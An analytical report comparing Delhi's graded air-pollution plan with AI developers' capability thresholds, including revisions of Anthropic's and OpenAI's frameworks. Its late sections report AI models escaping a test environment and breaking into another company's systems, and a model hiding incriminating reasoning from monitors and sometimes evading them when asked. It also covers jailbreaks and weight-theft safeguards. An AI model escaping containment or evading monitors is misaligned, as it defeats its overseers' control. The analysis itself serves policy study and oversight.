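The cap at 500 is part of the index's design, not a fraud. Stage IV, the top stage, starts at 450, so a capped reading is still high enough to trigger it. But the cap can lower the city average enough to change the stage. Suppose the nine dirtiest stations would read 700 without the cap, giving a city average of 458, which is Stage IV. With the cap they count as 500, the average is 412, and the plan calls only for Stage III.

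The cap also explains much of the gap between official figures and private apps, some of which have shown readings above 1,000. Many apps use the American scale, extend it past 500 and show the latest hour instead of a daily average. An hour at 500 micrograms of PM2.5 is about 850 on such an app and 500 on the Indian index, so a high app reading is not evidence that officials altered their data. At lower levels, such as 100 micrograms, the Indian figure is higher, at about 233 compared with 182 on the American scale.

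The national auditor's finding about the monitors is better established. The auditor reported that stations it inspected did not meet the official rules on location, so their readings could be inaccurate. The errors can go in either direction, because trees near a monitor tend to lower its readings and a busy road raises them.

None of this proves that Delhi's officials have manipulated readings to avoid triggering a stage. The statistical tests that economists used on Chinese and American data would be a good way to check, especially around AQI values of 400 and 450.

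### Did the plan clean the air?

Good evidence on this is much scarcer for Delhi than for northern China, where Dai and colleagues could study hundreds of alerts. Delhi declares its higher stages only a few times each winter. It usually lifts them when the wind returns, so a simple before-and-after comparison is as misleading as it was in Santiago.

Forecasters expected severe air from November 7 to 9, 2026, but the AQI was 364 on the morning of the 7th and 371 on Diwali, both below the severe band. Stage III and the calendar order may have kept it there, or the forecast may have been too pessimistic. When the AQI fell to 197 on November 17, Hindustan Times' *Delhi air pollution* (2026) credited stronger winds.

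The most careful estimate covers only alternate-day driving, which Delhi tried for two weeks in January 2016, before the plan existed. Economists including Michael Greenstone compared the city with its neighbors and found that PM2.5 was about 14% to 16% lower during the hours when the rule applied. They found no effect when Delhi tried it again that April, probably because cold, still winter air traps exhaust near the ground, while in April the exhaust disperses. Drivers may also have found ways around the rule by then. Strict traffic limits may therefore help in winter, but the plan leaves alternate-day driving optional even at Stage IV.

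The compulsory limits on cars are much narrower. If vehicles produce 20% of Delhi's PM2.5, the older cars covered by Stage III produce a tenth of that, and half of their owners obey, PM2.5 falls by 1%, which is too little to detect. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would also give a small reduction. The construction ban removes more dust, though much of it is coarser than PM2.5. Smoke from crop fires in neighboring states and other regional emissions reach the city whatever stage Delhi declares. In Hebei, by contrast, an alert could shut down steelworks that were among the province's largest polluters.

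The judges were probably right that temporary restrictions cannot fix Delhi's air, but the evidence does not show that the plan "failed". Lowering pollution by 5% on the worst days would be worthwhile, and nobody has measured the plan's effect well enough to rule out a reduction of that size. The truck inspections also suggest that parts of the plan may never have been properly tried.

### A court as enforcer

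Schelling argued that a promise to oneself needs a second party with standing to object. In Delhi that party has been the court, which is unusually powerful. Its pressure led to the plan, the use of forecasts, the inspections at the city's borders and the payments to workers. It seems unlikely that anyone else would have done this, since the commission answers to the national government, the police and the neighboring states often blame each other, and construction workers have little political influence. The court could summon the commission, the police and the states together and threaten to punish them.

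The November 2024 court hearings also seem to have changed the commission's behavior. In the first ten months of that year, officials could announce that they were waiting for wind to clear the air. After the hearings, they declared higher stages before pollution reached the published thresholds in December 2024, December 2025 and November 2026. The slow start to Stage II in October 2026 suggests that the change has lasted only for the higher stages, which the judges had asked about.

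The arrangement has been weaker on expertise. Judges rely on what lawyers tell them at a hearing and often decide within a day. In 2024 they closed every school, then reconsidered a week later because of concerns about meals and internet access, which an education official could have raised beforehand. They also kept the city at Stage IV for days after the air had improved, which hurt people who were out of work. They understandably did not trust the authorities to enforce the measures or pay the workers, but they were using the stage to put pressure on officials when it was supposed to reflect the danger in the air.

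The court has also been inconsistent, partly because judges retire and cases move between benches. One bench set thresholds of 350 and 400, but within a year the commission had returned to 401 and 450. In the spring of 2025 the court refused to relax a complete ban on fireworks in Delhi, but in October a different bench allowed people to celebrate Diwali with "green" fireworks, which are supposed to produce less smoke. These reversals give officials some excuse for waiting for the next hearing before they act.

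In November 2026 the Supreme Court turned to permanent controls. Hindustan Times' *SC turns focus to vehicular pollution, seeks action plan from Delhi* (2026) reported that the judges wanted plans from Delhi and three states, with hearings on vehicle emissions on November 23 and on waste, crop burning and fireworks on November 25. Los Angeles and Beijing made their greatest progress by cutting emissions on ordinary days, so that fewer days reached the alert levels.

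However, the courts have been reluctant to accept restrictions on themselves. Singh reports that on the day Stage III began, the Delhi High Court exempted lawyers and court staff from a restriction on older vehicles registered outside the city so that they could drive to work.

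## AI developers write capability thresholds, 2023 to 2025

AI developers began writing triggers for themselves in 2023. If they ignored one, they answered only to their own boards, whereas Delhi's officials answer to a court if they ignore their air quality trigger.

Under such a trigger, a developer tests each new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model has the ability, the developer must put set safeguards in place before releasing it, and sometimes before training it any further. If the safeguards aren't ready, the work stops until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and went to work there in 2025.)

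Some safeguards keep customers from misusing the model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and try to catch "jailbreaks", requests phrased to get around the refusals. Other safeguards keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Three frameworks

Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, because any dangerous information they gave was too unreliable to be much use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks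 do, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

If its models outran its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its own. (It dropped the promise in 2026, in a rewrite that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.)

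The policy also included a margin to reduce the risk of detecting dangerous capabilities too late. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. It aimed to set its warning tests to go off at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the warning would go off at 100. A model at 99 units would pass, but the next test, at 396, would set off the warning while the model was still well short of 600.

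OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower grades, which had played no practical part in the company's work. A model with High capability needs strong safeguards before release. At Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

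The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic science training | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Weapons, upper threshold | Substantial help for a moderately resourced state program | Help for experts in creating a highly dangerous new threat, or making one without human intervention |
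| AI research, lower threshold | Does all the work of a junior remote researcher | As useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| AI research, upper threshold | Two years of progress in one | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time |
| Cyberattacks | Under review, no threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems unaided |

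Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put release or development on hold, or "implement additional protocols". The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that the first version did not tie each level to particular safeguards, so the company could choose them case by case. That version therefore lacked the set responses that a graded trigger needs.

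At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. An American nuclear plant also declares its own emergencies, but the NRC checks afterward whether it got them right.

### The case for if-then rules

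Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about AI can still agree on an if-then rule, which requires safeguards once a model has dangerous abilities. Those who expect such abilities soon will expect the safeguards soon, and those who think the danger is remote lose little beyond the cost of testing. The rule also gives companies a reason to prepare. A steelworks that expects a shutdown order installs filters in advance, and Anthropic said its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for ASL-3.

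Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back for long in a race for large profits. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, he presents them as prototypes for regulation, which might follow in about two years. He also concedes that they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

Critics doubted that the promises would last. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts a February 2024 conversation with a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company. The researcher thought voluntary rules would work only until AI got close to human level, when competition would override them.

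Others suspected that companies would stop worrying about each danger once it appeared. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that anyone writing thresholds in 2020 would have included signs of deception by AI models, and that models have since shown such signs without triggering a pause. No developer had such a rule in 2020, so the example is hypothetical, but Anthropic did relax a real threshold. In 2023, early signs of self-replication were enough to require ASL-3. In October 2024, the company made that threshold a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought those abilities needed ASL-3 safeguards. That may have been correct, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own judgment.

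### A threshold without a meter

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (STEM means science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

This threshold is harder to apply than an AQI, which an agency calculates from a concentration and a published formula. Anthropic has to compare what attackers could achieve with the model, given funding and up to a year, with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. In its footnotes, Anthropic admits that "this comparison is hard to make in practice" and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of the abilities that worry it, which is confidential for good reason, so the public cannot see exactly what the threshold is.

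Testers cannot safely give untrained volunteers a laboratory and the model to see whether they make a weapon more often than a control group, so they use substitutes. Volunteers can do similar laboratory work with a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive. More often, testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Such tests are deliberately easier than making a weapon, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. A poor score is therefore reassuring, but a good one does not show that the model is dangerous.

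Even a laboratory test can be inconclusive. For example, 4 of 20 volunteers might succeed with the model and 1 of 20 without it. If the model made no difference, at least four of those five successes would still fall in the group that used it about 17% of the time.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try, because better prompts, extra tools or a little more training can bring out an ability the first test missed. A model that saw similar questions during training can look more capable than it is. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, much as the same air gets different AQI scores in Delhi and New York.

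The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, handled some of this uncertainty well by requiring the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or else act as if the model had crossed it. The American acid rain program handles missing data from power plants similarly, by assuming the worst. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which gives it more room to decide either way.

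That month Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. Anthropic (2026), a page that records the policy's history, shows that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to confirm the sixfold safety margin. The company judged the risk minimal. It extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Few companies publish their own violations, and both reasons are sensible, but in both cases Anthropic loosened a requirement it had missed.

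### If a rival doesn't stop

Both companies allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without any. In 2023 Anthropic limited this to an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI program was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. It also ruled out using other developers' dangerous models to excuse its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

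The clause in the second version was much wider and no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. As worded in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), it covered any leading developer that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that its models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult governments before acting.

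Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a similar clause in a section on "marginal risk", the extra risk that one more model adds. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It may do so only if it announces the change, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

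Karnofsky recommends including such clauses, and there is a real argument for them. A company that stops alone may lose its customers and influence while the danger arrives anyway. Local leaders around Beijing reasoned the same way about smog from their neighbors. But the clauses become easier to use as rivals become more reckless, because each further model adds less to a risk that is already high. OpenAI's third condition sets a minimum, but a very careless competitor would make it very low. Northern China dealt with this problem by imposing a common standard on the whole region, but AI developers had no such standard.

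### The first activations

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It explained in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if further tests were reassuring. A longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives the reasons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3, and testing takes longer as a model approaches a threshold. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

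Under ASL-3, separate AI models read requests and answers in real time and block those that would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the model weights and an early version of a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. Copying a one-terabyte file at one megabyte a second, for example, would take more than 11 days.

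OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). The system card for *GPT-5*, OpenAI's next main model, gives the same reason for applying the High safeguards to that model's reasoning version.

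Both companies acted without waiting for proof that their models had crossed a threshold, as nuclear operators must when a plant is about to pass an action level. By their own accounts, which make up most of the evidence, they honored the trigger. But doing so caused them fairly little disruption. The safeguards were ready, so both companies could release their products, and Anthropic expected its filters to block legitimate requests only in a narrow range of cases. Beijing's first red alert, by contrast, closed schools and took about half of the city's cars off the road. Neither activation tested whether a company would hold back a finished model if its safeguards were not ready.

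### Revisions in the same spring

Anthropic had changed its policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Opus 4. On March 31 it split its threshold for AI research in two. The old threshold covered models that could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up AI progress. After the split, a model that could do the entry-level researcher's work required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Only a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop thieves working for foreign states.

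Anthropic described the revision as a minor update to clarify which thresholds needed more than ASL-3. But in October 2024 it had indicated that a model able to do complex AI research on its own might need ASL-4 security or higher. The split therefore probably lowered the protection for models at the first level.

The same revision withdrew the 2023 promise to define the tests for the next safety level before training a model at the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider all the thresholds at each upgrade. Obsolete objected that the company had released an ASL-3 model without meeting its original promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that changes needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to account.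 Anthropic later added, correctly, that it had defined the ability thresholds above ASL-3, but it had not published the detailed warning tests it had also promised. The company disclosed the withdrawal in the policy's changelog, but the summary on its website mentioned only the commitment that replaced it.

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

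Anthropic reasoned that its weapons threshold concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Employees added little to that risk because few of them could steal the weights. For the AI research threshold, the company worried more about a model sabotaging its work from inside than about a stolen copy.

Critics on AI safety forums thought the change was bigger than it sounded. Outsiders did not know how many employees met the new definition, which might cover much of the technical staff. Hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff may not be able to stop criminals either. Some also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because the company was failing to meet it.

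The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but nobody has shown it is true. Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Its argument about jailbreaks is fairly good for weapons, because a jailbreak spreads more easily than a huge stolen file. The argument is weaker for AI research, because a rival or foreign government could use a stolen model to catch up.

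Anthropic published the change and its reasons, as Norway did when it raised its limit for reindeer meat. But outsiders had no way to check whether the company had met the old standard. An American nuclear plant operator would have needed the NRC's approval before making a comparable change.

### From promises to legal duties

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American law to require safety frameworks. It has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for even the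 smallest of these companies.

California's law lets each company decide what its framework contains. It sets no capability threshold, requires no particular safeguard and gives no official the power to block a release. A company that ignores its own threshold breaks the law, but it can legally loosen the threshold first if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The law still lets developers write their own thresholds, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat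 violations and creates a state office to oversee them.

The European Union's rules go furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it while Meta refused. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, but they must make them measurable, explain which risks they consider acceptable, and hold back a model whose risks exceed those. They must also give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

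## AI thresholds are reached and rewritten, 2026

California's law lets an AI developer loosen its thresholds if it publishes the new text and a justification. On February 24, 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, dropping its promise to stop work when safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, note that Anthropic had recently published a separate document to meet its legal duties, so the law probably had little bearing on version 3.0.

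In May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The table shows what happened to the main requirements.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Training or release stops | Anthropic explains in a public report whether the benefits justify the risk |
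| Model that helps amateurs make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Model that can replace a junior researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk | No threshold |
| Model that packs two years of AI progress into one | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop foreign states | Security research, monitoring and a public report |

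Security against foreign states became one of Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry. Under these recommendations, once AI can do the work of a top research team, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including a state-backed team or the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to promote the recommendations but said it could not commit to following them on its own.

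Anthropic also added two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, such as finding jailbreaks more effectively than hundreds of paid outsiders do. Anthropic grades its own progress toward these goals.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can show that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. The policy does not require a delay in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

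### A threshold too expensive to declare

Anthropic said it made the change mainly because one company cannot make AI safe by pausing alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its announcement also said that the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness over safety, and cited a study by the research organization RAND which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

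The other reason was the pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build defenses against state hackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments.

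Officials in Beijing and Delhi faced similar pressure when an alert meant closing schools or stopping construction, but few of them described it so frankly. A regime can reduce that pressure by making the response less disruptive, as Beijing did by exempting the cleanest factories, or by having someone unaffected by the response make the declaration. Anthropic instead removed the response, which makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous but means the admission no longer stops anything.

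Uncertain test results made the problem worse. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies to the danger. Instead, its models entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and newer models are available by the time such a trial ends.

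Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the old policy, because the work needed help from many departments that had other priorities. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The policy did less well on security, where staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought that ASL-3 had to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. His account lends some support to the critics who suspected in May 2025 that Anthropic had excluded such employees from ASL-3's requirements because it could not protect against them.

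### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and the old exit clause made every commitment conditional. They also thought that keeping the promise and then invoking the clause would have been worse, because the company would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. They valued the Risk Reports because no other leading company explained its decisions in such a structured way.

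They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it was costly, while few people would notice a worrying paragraph in a report. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They argued that if the problem is that rivals won't stop, Anthropic should lobby harder for laws that would make them.

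The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the harsher reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. When a critic complained online that the conditions for a pause were vague, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because people decided whether to work for or support the company partly on that basis.

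Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression of a binding promise but thinks people should judge each revision on its merits. Habryka, who partly agrees, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and did not want Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would, but he thought the company should still face consequences for breaking its word.

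That seems right. Anthropic changed the policy openly, gave its reasons and did so before it had declared a model over the upper thresholds. Waiting until a model crossed one would have looked much worse. But the company also expected to reach those thresholds soon, and no outsider had to approve the change. Mowshowitz also points out that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold, whereas the old clause applied only if a rival had crossed one or was about to.

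### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next four and a half months. It lists the changes in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This was an improvement, because version 3.0 had required such a review only when a model was past the AI research threshold and the published report left out important information.

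The February wording of the upper weapons threshold covered significant help in making weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 widened the threshold to include weapons comparable to COVID-19, but added a requirement that the model be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the work. A model that significantly helped an expert team but could not replace such a specialist would have met the February threshold and might not meet the new one.

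The AI research threshold caused the most trouble. Version 3.1 adjusted how Anthropic would apply it, and version 3.4 revised it again. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

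Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a measure that combines computing power and better methods. If this measure normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years of growth in one, or 81-fold. If growth would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold, they have also doubled the pace. But the threshold is not met, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue as it was, whereas the threshold is supposed to catch a runaway acceleration. This is a fair argument, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic has redefined this safety threshold three times in five months, which gives outsiders little reason to rely on it.

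None of these versions has a threshold for cyberattacks. The older policy only listed them as a subject under review, and version 3.0 dropped the reference. Mexico City had no trigger for PM2.5 when the smoke arrived in 2019, and Anthropic was similarly unprepared in the summer of 2026, when hacking became the most pressing danger from AI models.

### Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A different model, Astra, then became the first that OpenAI placed at Critical, the top level of its Preparedness Framework.

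| Date | What OpenAI announced | What stopped or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks | Astra work that did not meet new security controls stopped |
| August 18 | It had paused some training for two weeks and would revise the framework | Its largest planned training run was on hold; some Astra training continued |
| September 1 | Astra was Critical | The large run had restarted on August 28; some smaller runs were still on hold |
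| September 3 | Astra was on general release | Only selected testers got its most advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI made the declaration quickly and, as in 2025, without waiting for proof. The company explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It also told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

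OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In work with experts, it devised its own attack on a well-defended browser, which took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

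A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. The examples OpenAI published cover only a browser and an operating system, which falls short of "many". The company may have had more evidence that it kept private for good reason, or may have read the threshold cautiously. There is no evidence that it tried to avoid the rating.

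In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations to test Astra's abilities. Such a test could check the company's declaration, much as the NRC reviews nuclear emergencies afterward. But the evidence OpenAI published for the rating on September 1 included no results from those bodies.

### Did OpenAI halt?

It is less clear whether OpenAI carried out the prescribed response. Under its framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

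OpenAI has a good case that it complied. The required halt lasts only until the company has specified the safeguards, and on August 7 it published a list of controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It stopped Astra work that didn't meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff had to investigate the most serious warnings within 30 minutes or pause the work. The largest training run was still on hold on August 18, long after OpenAI could have finished writing a list of safeguards.

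However, development never entirely stopped, although an ordinary reader would expect "halt further development" to mean that it would. Some Astra training and testing already met the new controls and continued. The two-week training pause may not have been a response to the threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described it alongside the framework's promise to pause at Critical, but on September 1 OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the break-in at Hugging Face to harden its training systems. The large run that it held back for longer was for future versions of Astra, and it restarted four days before the company confirmed that Astra was Critical.

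OpenAI also decided for itself what a Critical standard was and whether it had met it, during the same weeks in which it was preparing to sell the model. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out after the 2025 revision that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. The framework therefore had a threshold with an unfinished response, rather like the plants near Pittsburgh in 1975 that had no approved plan for what to shut down. (The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.)

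The safeguards left some doubt. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to jailbreak it for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the remaining 8.5% would still give a determined attacker many successes if nothing else stopped them. OpenAI had other defenses, including monitors that read the model's reasoning. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The same document reports that Astra was better at respecting security limits and that the evasion mostly appeared when testers asked for it.

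By the standard used for smog and nuclear alerts, OpenAI declared the right level on time but only partly carried out the prescribed measures. The bigger problem is the word "specified" in the rule. A company can satisfy it by writing a document, so the framework would have allowed a halt of one day. If the rule had said "implemented" and required an outsider to confirm it, it would be clear whether OpenAI complied.

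The loose wording may also explain why OpenAI declared so readily. Reaching Anthropic's upper thresholds could have meant a pause of years, and its staff felt pressure not to declare them. OpenAI could decide how long its own halt would last, and it released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. The Critical rating also signaled to customers that the model was unusually powerful. As Karnofsky argued, a company is more likely to declare honestly when the required response is less disruptive, but OpenAI's declaration doesn't show whether a company would do so when the response is very disruptive.

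OpenAI had said in August that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On November 18 it published safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access, and that training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards are much more specific than the August list, but they came 11 weeks after the release. The 2025 framework also has no level above Critical, so a far more capable successor would not trigger anything new.

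### Six weeks that no threshold required

The day after OpenAI's August 18 announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because its guardrails prevented behavior that might require one. Anthropic announced its own delay three months later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

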